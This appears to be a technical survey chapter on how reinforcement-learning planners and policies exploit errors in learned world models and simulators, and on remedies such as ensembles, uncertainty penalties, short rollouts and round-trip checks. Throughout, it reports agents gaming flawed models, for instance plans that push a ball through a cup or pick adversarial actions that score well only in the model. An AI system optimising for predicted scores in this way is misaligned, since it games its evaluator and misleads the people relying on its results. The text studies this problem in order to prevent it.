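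A neural network policy with fewer weights than the environment has states can't make every small change to its action probabilities independently, so the set of policies it can represent is not rich in the theorem's sense. The gradient argument still applies to the weights, because wherever the predicted and true gradients point in different directions, some small adjustment looks like an improvement but makes the policy worse.

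### Models that are right about value

A model can be wrong about almost everything in its environment and still rank all policies correctly. Suppose a robot works in a room where a television is on. If the model never predicts the next picture correctly, its transition error is close to 100%. But the pictures affect neither the robot nor its rewards, so getting them wrong does not change the choice of plan.

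Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into a criterion for models. Planners often score a state with a Bellman update, which adds the expected next reward to the discounted average value of the states that may follow. Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and value estimates if they produce the same updates. They may predict different next states, provided the average values match.

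This also affects how engineers should train a model too small to represent everything. They usually train it to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, which can use up capacity on irrelevant detail, like the brick walls in the Doom experiment. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. Value equivalence becomes a stricter criterion as more policies and value estimates are added, until only a perfect model satisfies it.

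A later version, from *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), avoids that collapse by requiring only that the model give each policy its true long-run value. Many imperfect models can meet this condition for all policies at once, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in reality. These models fall under the inevitability theorem's first exception, because a model that values every policy correctly also ranks them correctly. It is enough to get the values right for policies that always take the same action in the same state.

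MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model along these lines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's training compares predicted rewards, values and choices of action with their targets, and doesn't require the model to reconstruct observations. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this training reduces an upper limit on the error in policy values. A change to MuZero based on their analysis gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

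The guarantee requires training to cover every policy the planner might choose. Grimm and colleagues point out that if training leaves out just one policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, the model may underrate it and the planner may miss it. The model could also overrate a bad policy that training left out. In practice, an agent can check values only for policies it has tried, while a search in the model is meant to find new ones.

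## Simulated walking robots and the methods that restrain the planner

Researchers have developed most of the practical remedies for model exploitation on a small set of simulated robots. The half-cheetah is a flat two-legged runner, the hopper has one leg, the walker two and the ant four, and the humanoid has a full body. In most tasks, the agent earns reward for moving forward. The "real" environment is itself a physics simulator, usually MuJoCo, and the learned model is trained on recordings of it. The results therefore don't show how a physical robot would behave. However, researchers can easily measure true returns and can give the planner the true physics for comparison.

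### Averaging over possible models

Many models can usually fit a limited set of recordings. A planner that averages each plan's score across several of them is less likely to be misled by one model's errors than a planner that relies on a single model. Suppose one of five models gives an unfamiliar movement a score of 10 and the other four give it −5. A planner that has only the first model will choose the movement, but its average score across all five is −2.

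PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, averages in this way over all the models that are plausible under a Gaussian process. For each state and action, the Gaussian process predicts a bell curve of possible next states, which is wider where there is less data. PILCO passes its uncertainty about the current state through the model, fits a new bell curve to the result, and repeats this up to the horizon. It then adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward over these futures. On a physical cart with a hinged pole, PILCO learned to swing the pole up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of practice.

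Gaussian processes become slow as the amount of data and the number of state variables grow. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that a planner using a Gaussian process slightly outperformed their own on a simulated cart and pole, but they could not feasibly run it on their three harder tasks. For tasks like these, researchers turned to neural networks, which handle more data but can be badly wrong in situations the data doesn't cover.

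Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, fitted a single neural network to the recorded steps, without any averaging. They trained a policy inside it, used that policy to collect more data, and repeated the cycle. On a simulated swimmer, the predicted return rose during a round of training while the true return fell. They attribute this to states with little data, where the network's errors happened to favour the policy. Testing the network on held-out recordings, the usual protection against overfitting, did not help enough, because those recordings come from states that earlier policies had visited, and training moves the policy away from those states.

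Their method, ME-TRPO, fits several networks to the same data, varying only their initial weights and the order in which they see the data. At every step of a simulated rollout, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state, so a policy can't rely on any one network's mistakes. After every five updates, the program tests the policy in each network separately. It ends the round soon after the share of networks in which the policy has improved falls below 70%. The agent then collects another 3,000 real steps (6,000 for the humanoid).

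Kurutach and colleagues compared a single network with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20. Performance kept improving as they added networks, most clearly on the half-cheetah and the ant. The full method matched agents that learn without a model while using about a hundredth of the data. However, the tasks were easier than usual because episodes lasted 100 or 200 steps instead of the standard 1,000, which gave errors less time to compound.

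How the program combines the networks also matters. When it used the mean or median of their predictions at each step, the half-cheetah's performance declined late in training, as it does when a policy overfits. Averaging the predictions produces a single model, whose errors the policy can exploit. Using one network for each whole rollout and averaging across rollouts also did not fully prevent overfitting.

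Kurutach and colleagues also tried ending each round according to the policy's performance in the real environment. This did worse than checking performance in the ensemble, even though the real environment should be the best check. They conclude that the rule was too cautious. Training stopped so early that the policies explored less, which gave the model poorer data to learn from. When an agent can keep collecting data, some exploitation of the model's errors is useful because it leads the agent to states where the model needs correcting.

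Chua and colleagues used an ensemble for planning instead of policy training. Their method, PETS, searches over action sequences with the cross-entropy method and replans after each step. Each of its five networks is fitted to its own random resample of the data and predicts a bell curve over the next state. The width of the curves represents randomness in the environment, and disagreement between networks represents a lack of data. To score an action sequence, PETS starts 20 copies of the current state, sends them through different networks, draws each next state from the predicted curve, and averages the rewards.

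On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less data than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard methods that learn without a model. A single network that predicted one next state did worst. An ensemble of these networks did better, a single network that predicted a bell curve of possible next states did slightly better still, and an ensemble of that second kind did best on every task except the cart and pole.

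These experiments show that representing uncertainty helps, but they don't show how much of the gain came from less exploitation of model errors. Chua and colleagues did not report predicted returns next to true ones, and an ensemble may just predict better when data are scarce. Their learning curves also plot the highest reward reached so far, so the curves can never fall and would hide a late collapse like the one Kurutach and colleagues saw with the half-cheetah.

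### Short rollouts from real states

Another way to limit the damage is to use the model for only a few steps at a time. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that separates the length of a rollout from the length of the task. The program stores every state the agent has visited in the real environment. It picks stored states at random, runs the current policy from each for k steps in an ensemble of networks, and trains the policy on the results using SAC. The agent can practise the 900th step of a run without simulating the 899 before it. A learned value function estimates the reward from the rest of the run.

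A short rollout has its own cost. The stored states come from earlier policies, so they may differ from those the new policy would reach. Janner and colleagues prove a bound that includes both problems. Let p be the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities since it collected the data, and m the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor γ and an effective horizon h, their bound simplifies to:

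true return ≥ return estimated from the short rollouts − 2(γᵏh²p + khm)

Adding a step to the rollouts reduces the first term in the brackets by γᵏhp and increases the second by hm, so it is worthwhile as long as γᵏp is greater than m. With γ at 0.99, a policy shift of 10% and a model error of 9%, the best length is 11 steps. If the model error is 10% or more, the best length is zero.

In an earlier version of the bound, Janner and colleagues made a worst-case assumption about the model's error under a new policy, setting m to the error on old data plus 2p. Since m is then always greater than p, the best choice is never to use the model. They therefore measured how the error changes as the policy differs more from the one that collected the data, and found that it grows more slowly when the model is trained on more data. This justifies some use of the model, but the bound still guarantees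 nothing in practice. In the example with 11 steps, it allows a gap of nearly 2,000 when the highest possible return is 100.

MBPO did as well on the ant after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On the hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough for them, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn well.

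Janner and colleagues also tested for exploitation. They ran a trained hopper policy in both the model and the real environment and found that the two returns were highly correlated. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the true return, whereas exploitation would usually produce an overestimate. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough. The test covers only policies produced by training, in an agent that kept collecting data, so it does not show how the model would have scored other policies that a stronger search might find.

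Longer rollouts would help with tasks whose rewards come late. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, put the reasonable limit for their type of world model at 15 to 20 steps. They tried to plan further ahead by adding a second model that covers several time steps in each prediction. The combined system worked but did not beat ordinary methods, and they identify exploitation of the second model as a central obstacle.

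### Penalties when no new data can arrive

ME-TRPO, PETS and MBPO all return to the real environment regularly, so a policy that exploits an error soon produces data that can correct it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings, so an exploited error stays in the model until someone uses the finished policy. The recordings might come from a hospital or from a robot that is too expensive to risk.

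Averaging the models' scores is a weak defence because it does not count uncertainty against a plan. If one of five models gives an unfamiliar movement a score of 10 and the others give it 0, its average is 2, which beats a familiar movement that reliably earns 1. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, lower the score of any plan that enters states where the model is uncertain.

MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward at every step:

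penalized reward = predicted reward − λu

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO computes u from the largest variance that any network in the ensemble predicts. The agent then trains on the penalized rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

The guarantee builds on the simulation lemma. With rewards between 0 and 1, a transition error of d at one step can inflate the predicted return by at most d(h − 1). If the penalty is at least that large at every step, no policy's penalized return can exceed its true return. The true return of the policy with the highest penalized return is then lower than any other policy's by at most twice the total penalty that the other policy would incur in the model. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the penalties are small.

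This argument holds only if the penalty covers the model's true error for every state and action, including those missing from the data. A neural network's predicted variance doesn't guarantee this. Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, where the penalty matters most. A safe penalty would also be large. With an effective horizon of 100, a transition error of 1% requires a penalty of 0.99, almost all the reward available in a step. Users of MOPO instead tune the penalty's weight λ, and a value chosen for good results may not meet the guarantee's condition.

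MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, treats a pair of state and action as unknown if the largest disagreement between the networks' predictions for it exceeds a threshold. In the model, any unknown pair leads to a halting state that has a large negative reward and that the agent can never leave. Kearns and Singh had used a similar state for unfamiliar parts of an environment, but their agent could visit those parts to collect data. MOReL's guarantee assumes that the model is accurate to within a fixed limit on every pair it treats as known. The guarantee is weaker the more readily the best policy enters unknown states, because the agent learns to avoid them even when they are good.

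This kind of pessimism works well on the usual tests. D4RL is a standard collection of recordings made by policies of varying skill, with scores scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. In a comparison by Sims, Lu and colleagues (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), MOPO outscored plain imitation of the recordings on all twelve datasets for the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. For example, MOPO scored 73 and imitation scored 43 on the half-cheetah recordings from a moderately skilled policy.

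### A ball that passes through the cup

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that an ensemble can also miss an error. They compared planning in learned models with planning in the true physics on five simulated tasks. Each task had a fixed set of 500 recorded episodes, which included clumsy and near-optimal behaviour. The planner used the cross-entropy method and averaged predicted rewards over five networks.

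On four of the tasks, the learned models did almost as well as the true physics. In one of these, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, the planner sometimes tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks had enough data on collisions and predicted them when Lutter and colleagues played back fixed sequences of actions. The predicted ball passed through the wall only under a sequence found by the search. On the fifth task, getting a humanoid to stand, every learned model failed, and the planner found actions that made the simulated body float in midair.

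Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. With the true physics, the planner rarely overestimated the reward. With the learned models it often overestimated it, and with the humanoid it did so at nearly every step. Ensembles helped but did not remove the problem. An ensemble doubled the reward in the ball task and raised it by up to 20% in the others, compared with a single network that predicts one next state, but using more than five networks added little.

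The networks probably shared the error, because they had the same design and were trained on the same data. A cup wall is also hard to represent, since a tiny change in the ball's position decides whether it bounces or continues. If all five networks model that abrupt change as a gradual one in the same place, averaging their scores cannot reveal the error. Lutter and colleagues did not add a penalty for disagreement, so their result is more direct evidence against averaging than against MOPO or MOReL. But those penalties also depend on the networks disagreeing or predicting high variance where they are wrong, so they would not detect an error that all the networks share and predict with low variance.

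Ordinary measures of accuracy were a poor guide to choosing a model. Training the networks to predict up to about five steps ahead improved planning. Training on much longer sequences kept reducing prediction error, but it lowered the reward on the ball task and on a task in which a finger spins an object. In the ball task, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although its prediction error was ten times that of models with finer steps. The ball's exact path after a bounce hardly matters for catching it, as long as the ball can't go through the cup.

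### Failure with the true physics

A perfect model would fix offline learning if model errors were its only problem. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true physics and leaving everything else unchanged. They used MOBILE, the strongest penalty method at the time. The result also applies to any other method whose only safeguard is a penalty for model uncertainty, because with the true physics there is no uncertainty, all the penalties are zero, and the methods become identical.

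| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true physics | RAVL, true physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 107 | 17 | 102 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walker, medium skill | 88 | 7 | 101 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115 | 8 | 104 |
| Half-cheetah, medium skill | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108 | 85 | 109 |

Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy. They say the penalty methods fail completely, which is true of the hopper and walker results in the table but not of the half-cheetah results. The score fell by at least 84% on five of the nine datasets they tested and hardly changed on two.

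The cause is how these methods combine short rollouts with a value function. They follow MBPO's basic procedure, starting rollouts from recorded states and running them for k steps. Training corrects the value estimate for each current state with a Bellman update, using the estimate for the next state. Some states are too far from the recorded ones for any policy to reach before the last step. These states appear in the training data only as next states, so training uses their value estimates but never corrects them. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states.

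If the value estimate for a state is left uncorrected, it may be far too high. The policy learns to head for that state, and the overestimate spreads to the states that lead there. On the walker, the value estimates grew exponentially. To justify them, the predicted rewards would have needed to be around 100 million per step, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. The policy was exploiting errors in the value function, and a more accurate physics model does not remove those errors.

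Sims and colleagues checked the explanation in a simple task, moving a point around a plane. Training with rollouts of 10 steps failed even though the physics was exact and a full episode was only 30 steps long. The agent learned the task when they supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states used in training.

In practice the correct values are unknown, so RAVL trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate. Their estimates tend to diverge for states they were never trained on, so the lowest estimate there is usually well below the average. Chang and colleagues later used the same technique to stop a planner from choosing actions whose values are overestimated. With learned models, RAVL roughly matches the best penalty methods without penalizing model uncertainty.

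The same tests suggest why the older penalties worked. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recordings, where the networks' predictions also differ most. A penalty meant for model errors therefore also discourages the agent from visiting these states. Sims and colleagues found that the two kinds of uncertainty rise together. They argue that on D4RL, where learned models are very accurate, this accidental effect is probably the main benefit of the penalties.

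That conclusion does not apply to every failure blamed on the model. Lutter and colleagues planned without a value function and got good results with the true physics, so edge-of-reach states cannot explain why the ball passed through the cup. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks may involve both problems, and suggest combining RAVL with a penalty for model uncertainty.

### Repairing the model

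Penalties keep an agent away from uncertain states whether or not those states are bad. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) object that this limits exploration and the ability to handle new situations, which are the main reasons for using a model. They propose correcting the model with human judgements when new recordings are unavailable. A person who cannot demonstrate a task may still notice at once that an object has passed through a wall.

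In one method, a judge compares two short simulated sequences and picks the more realistic one. Training then raises the probability that the model gives the preferred sequence relative to the other. The judge must ignore success at the task, because a judge asked which of two routes through a maze is better might choose the one that cuts through a wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's error.

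One comparison carries much less information than a recorded step. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to reach an accuracy similar to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW therefore starts with a trained ensemble and requests comparisons mostly for states where the networks disagree. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while comparisons from random states made it worse.

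So far, Bhamidipaty and colleagues have measured only the repaired model's prediction error and the disagreement among its networks, not the return of a policy trained in it. Lutter and colleagues found that lower prediction error does not always produce better plans. The judgements used for the repair also came from a program that knew the true dynamics rather than from people. RENEW chooses its questions by where the networks disagree, so it would ask few questions about an error like the missing cup wall if all the networks shared it.

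## World models learned from images, where longer planning gave worse plans

Like the Doom predictor, world models that learn from images usually predict compressed codes instead of pixels. These models are called latent world models, and the network that turns an image into a code is the encoder.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) explains how planners use one such model, DINO-WM, which uses an encoder already trained in other work and learns only to predict codes. Instead of a reward, the user supplies an image of the goal, such as the agent standing in another room, which the encoder also turns into a code. The planner rolls out a candidate plan from the current code and calculates its predicted cost, the sum of the squared differences between the last predicted code and the goal's code. If codes had only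 two numbers and the model predicted (0.2, 0.9) for a goal at (0.5, 0.5), the predicted cost would be 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The true cost is the same sum, calculated with the code of the image that the environment actually produces.

This distance can be a poor measure of progress even when every prediction is right. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that stretching the codes in one direction leaves a perfect model perfect but can change which of two goals is closer. In TwoRoom, where an agent has to pass through a door, a spot just across the wall may be many steps away. When Sommer and Schilling replaced the distance with a learned estimate of the steps remaining, the cross-entropy method's success on goals 100 steps away rose from 13% to 73% with one world model and hardly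 changed with another. On an arm-reaching task, the same replacement made the planner worse. A failed plan therefore does not prove that a prediction was wrong. Comparing predicted with true cost avoids this problem because both use the same distance.

### How the search loses good plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) made this comparison after every round of a search. Its main example is DINO-WM on Wall, another task with two rooms and a door. In each round, the cross-entropy method draws 300 sequences of 25 actions and fits its bell curve to the best 30. Tian and colleagues then took the centre of the bell curve as the plan and executed it in the simulator.

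Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, the usual length. A 60-round search ended at 28%. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after round 11.

On 122 of the 148 problems, the planner found a plan that reached the goal in at least one round, but on 64 of those its final plan failed. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare the successful plan with the failed one, the failed one had the lower predicted cost. They call such plans adversarial, after images that a program adjusts until a classifier mislabels them.

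To see why this happens, they executed 50 candidates from single rounds. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in the true cost. By round 20, this had dropped to 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error, probably because the candidates had become very similar by then, leaving few real differences to choose between.

They ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. LeWM and JEPA-WM are two other latent world models. Among the tasks, Cube and PushT involve moving objects, PointMaze involves navigation, and Reacher involves controlling a two-jointed arm. The last column shows the results with the round-trip check, a remedy that Tian and colleagues propose.

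| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost by the final plan | Final success | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
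| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

(For MPPI, the losses refer to the average of the sampled plans and the success rates to a single sampled plan.)

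Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM has both the best and the worst results, so the world model alone does not determine how much a long search hurts.

Longer planning does less harm when the agent can replan. The standard settings for Wall stop each search after 10 rounds, before the decline, and have the agent plan again from where it ends up. The cross-entropy method then solves 88% of the problems by its second plan. Most benchmarks report only this kind of result, so the failures were easy to miss.

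### A mistake in the training data

The extreme result on Wall comes from a mismatch between the images and the stored positions in the recordings. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned from both, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

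Tian and colleagues confirmed this by correcting the positions and training the model a little further. Success rose to 82%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. In a smaller test on 50 problems, the same extra training with the faulty positions gave only 42% success. The usual accuracy check had not revealed the fault, because the model's error on held-out recordings was normal.

Wall is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is, though it does show a search finding a mistake that people had missed. Tian and colleagues traced the cause only for Wall. On TwoRoom, a technical correction cut LeWM's error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

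### Warning signs that did not work

One simple precaution is to limit every action to the range found in the training data. On Wall this raised the success rate from 39% to 52%, but on Cube and TwoRoom it lowered the rate by 3 and 7 percentage points. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been outside the range. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

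Tian and colleagues also tried to tell failing plans from successful ones by how unusual their predicted futures looked. Given one plan of each kind, the distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example identified the failing one 47% of the time on Wall and 46% on Cube, where chance is 50%. The best of several other novelty scores reached 56% and 63%. These scores fail because the planner has already selected for a predicted future that looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image.

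Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble helped more, raising success on Wall to 61% with five predictors. All five presumably learned from the same faulty positions, so they would have shared much of the error.

### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check works backwards from the predicted codes to the actions. Before planning, Tian and colleagues train a small network on the recordings to estimate what the agent did between two consecutive states, given their codes.

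The three world models predict one code for every block of five actions, and two consecutive codes don't determine the five actions between them. For example, a step right followed by a step left ends in the same place as the reverse. But on tasks like Wall, the codes do determine the sum of the actions, so the network estimates that sum. On TwoRoom, its estimates accounted for 96% of the variation in the sums. A network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than predicting their average.

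During the search, the world model rolls out each candidate plan as usual. The small network then reads every pair of consecutive predicted codes and estimates the summed action. The program squares the difference between this estimate and the sum in the plan, and averages over the five blocks. It adds the resulting mismatch to the cost:

penalized cost = predicted cost + β × (spread of costs ÷ spread of mismatches) × mismatch

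The spreads are standard deviations across the candidates in that round, and β, usually between 0.25 and 2, sets the strength of the penalty. A plan that doesn't exploit the model's errors should have a small mismatch, because the predicted codes show the movement that the plan specifies. On Wall, the predicted codes did not support the movements that the adversarial plans specified. The penalty doesn't have to identify every bad plan, but it must outweigh the amount by which the model wrongly scores the bad plan above the best good one.

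With the check, success on Wall after 30 rounds rises from 39% to 76%, compared with 82% for the model with corrected data. Stopping the ordinary search at its best round would give 56%. The planner takes at most 3.1% more time with the check, and nobody has to find the fault in the recordings.

The check slows the damage from a long search but doesn't stop it. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search from 30 rounds to 60, success on Wall with the check fell 11 points to 65%. The check also seems to hurt some planners that had no problem without it, such as the cross-entropy method with JEPA-WM on PushT. Tian and colleagues advise first measuring what share of solved problems a planner loses, and leaving the planner alone if that share is low.

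In principle, the check can also miss a prediction that gets the arm's movement right but is wrong about what happens to an object, because the actions may still match the codes.

### Retraining the model on the planner's own plans

Sommer and Schilling found errors of that type on Cube, a task in which a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down elsewhere. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that has learned to improve plans. It needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method. In some of RP1's failures, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWM predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway.

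Sommer and Schilling ran the planner in the simulator, recorded its successes and failures, trained the world model further on these recordings and then retrained the planner. After one round, false grasps were much rarer and success rose from 92.7% to 95.0%. With another world model, PLDM, success rose from 85.3% to 93.3% after two rounds. Doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time on this task, so the improvements are larger relative to what a planner can add. They ran two rounds for both models and used validation tests to choose which round to report. They do not know when the planner will start exploiting the world model's errors again.

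Parthasarathy and colleagues had tried a similar cycle with planners that follow gradients. These planners calculate how a small change to each action would affect the predicted cost, then adjust all the actions at once. They take about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method, but easily arrive at actions unlike any in the recordings.

In online world modelling, the planner plans from the start of a recorded sequence to its end, the simulator executes the plan, and the true result is added to the training data. Adversarial world modelling, which needs no simulator, slightly alters recorded codes and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to still predict the recorded outcome. The table gives success rates for a single plan.

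| World model | PushT, gradient | PushT, cross-entropy | PointMaze, gradient | PointMaze, cross-entropy | Wall, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM | 54% | 78% | 24% | 90% | 10% |
| After online training | 52% | 90% | 14% | 62% | 18% |
| After adversarial training | 82% | 94% | 70% | 88% | 34% |

Training on the planner's own plans gave mixed results, and on PointMaze it made both planners worse. It worked better when the agent could replan, raising the gradient planner's success rate on PointMaze from 68% to 88%. Adversarial training improved the gradient planner on all three tasks.

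On PushT, the original model made larger errors on the planner's sequences than on experts' sequences. Both kinds of training removed this difference, but only adversarial training helped the gradient planner. Parthasarathy and colleagues explain that adversarial training also smooths the predicted cost, which makes the gradient planner less likely to get stuck. Part of the improvement may therefore come from easier search rather than less exploitation.

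When no simulator or robot is available to provide the true outcome, RENEW, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, could in principle repair a latent model from comparisons of simulated sequences, without the original training data. But the advantage of asking about uncertain states shrank in larger mazes. On 5-by-5 mazes it raised accuracy to 96.5%, compared with 89.7% for randomly chosen questions, while on 20-by-20 mazes accuracy was 94.9% and 93.2%. A human judge would also need a decoder to turn codes back into pictures, and DINO-WM plans without one. The judge would easily spot a cube that sticks to an empty gripper, but might miss an agent that moves half as far as it should.

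### Where a world model goes wrong

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such errors occur mainly where training data are scarce. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and distinguished three kinds of failure. The encoder may misrepresent the scene, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from the training data. The model may predict much the same future whatever the agent does. Finally, a rollout may depart from the task's dynamics, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

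Three warning signals each had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with these errors. The first is how much the predicted code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts as the model refines it, and the third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Tian and colleagues, whose warning signs were close to useless, because the two studies tested different signals on different sequences. Hansen and Wang used held-out recordings, which no planner had selected for a good predicted outcome. A signal can work well on such recordings and still fail on the plans that a search selects.

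Hansen and Wang also used this exploitation to collect training data. They had a planner search for the sequences with the highest warning signal, executed those in the simulator, and trained the model on the results. They compared this method with other ways of collecting data, using 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks. The middle column gives the accuracy of predicted images relative to repeating the last frame. An increase of 3 decibels means half the squared error. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

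| Source of the new recordings | Accuracy of predicted images | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No new recordings | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Search for high warning signals | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

The search for errors achieved results within about 10% of those from expert and human data, without needing an expert. Adding recordings of an agent that does nothing made the predicted images much more accurate, but the planner did worse than with no new recordings. Each planning score is based on only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little.

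A best score of 0.390 is weak support for calling the problem "preventable". Missing data is also only part of the explanation. On Wall, the recordings contained plenty of movement but gave the wrong positions for it, and more recordings with the same fault would not have helped.

### Agents that transfer anyway

Agents trained inside a world model can still do well outside it. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings and outperformed specialized methods. As far as Hafner and colleagues knew, it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. An earlier account, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that every agent trained on the game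 found diamonds within 100 million steps.

Like MBPO, Dreamer trains its policy on short rollouts from real states, here 16 steps long. Its value function learns from both recorded and simulated sequences. The agent keeps acting in the real environment, choosing actions directly from the policy without search, and training on the new recordings can correct model errors that the policy exploits. The model also mixes 1% randomness into its predicted codes, so it can never become deterministic like the Doom predictor at low temperature.

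Hafner and colleagues introduced that last feature to prevent sudden jumps in the training error. They credit Dreamer's success to techniques that keep learning stable when rewards and images differ greatly between tasks. Dreamer's resistance to model exploitation may be a side effect of its design. Larger versions of Dreamer scored higher and needed less real experience.

Dreamer 4, the agent that learned to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, is stronger evidence because it had no chance to correct its world model. Hafner and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, with a hundredth of the data. It also beat agents that only imitate the recordings, so practice inside its 2-billion-parameter world model must have added something. But practice doesn't explain all of its lead, because imitation itself worked better when it used the world model's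 internal codes than when it started from scratch or from Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model.

A trained policy may also be less able to exploit a model than a planner is. The planner on Wall could fit its 25 actions to the model's errors around one start and one goal. A policy must use the same weights in every situation, so exploiting an error that helps from only one state improves its overall score little. This protection is limited, because RP1 also learns a single rule for all problems and still came to rely on grasps that missed the cube.

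## Robots trained in physics simulators

In the experiments described so far, the "real" environment was also a computer program. A physical robot has motors that lag, sensors that misread and joints that wear out. Its model is usually a physics simulator that engineers wrote by hand. The difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the robot is called the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap in older work.

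### Noise for evolved controllers

Researchers encountered the gap between simulation and reality in the early 1990s, when they began to evolve controllers for small wheeled robots. An evolutionary program tests a population of controllers in simulation, breeds new ones from those that score well, and repeats this for many generations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it a "near certainty" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

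Some early attempts supported his view, as Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey report in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). Controllers developed in a crude model of a Lego robot behaved quite differently on the real one. Another group evolved controllers in simulation for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. These transferred badly at first, but worked after a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself.

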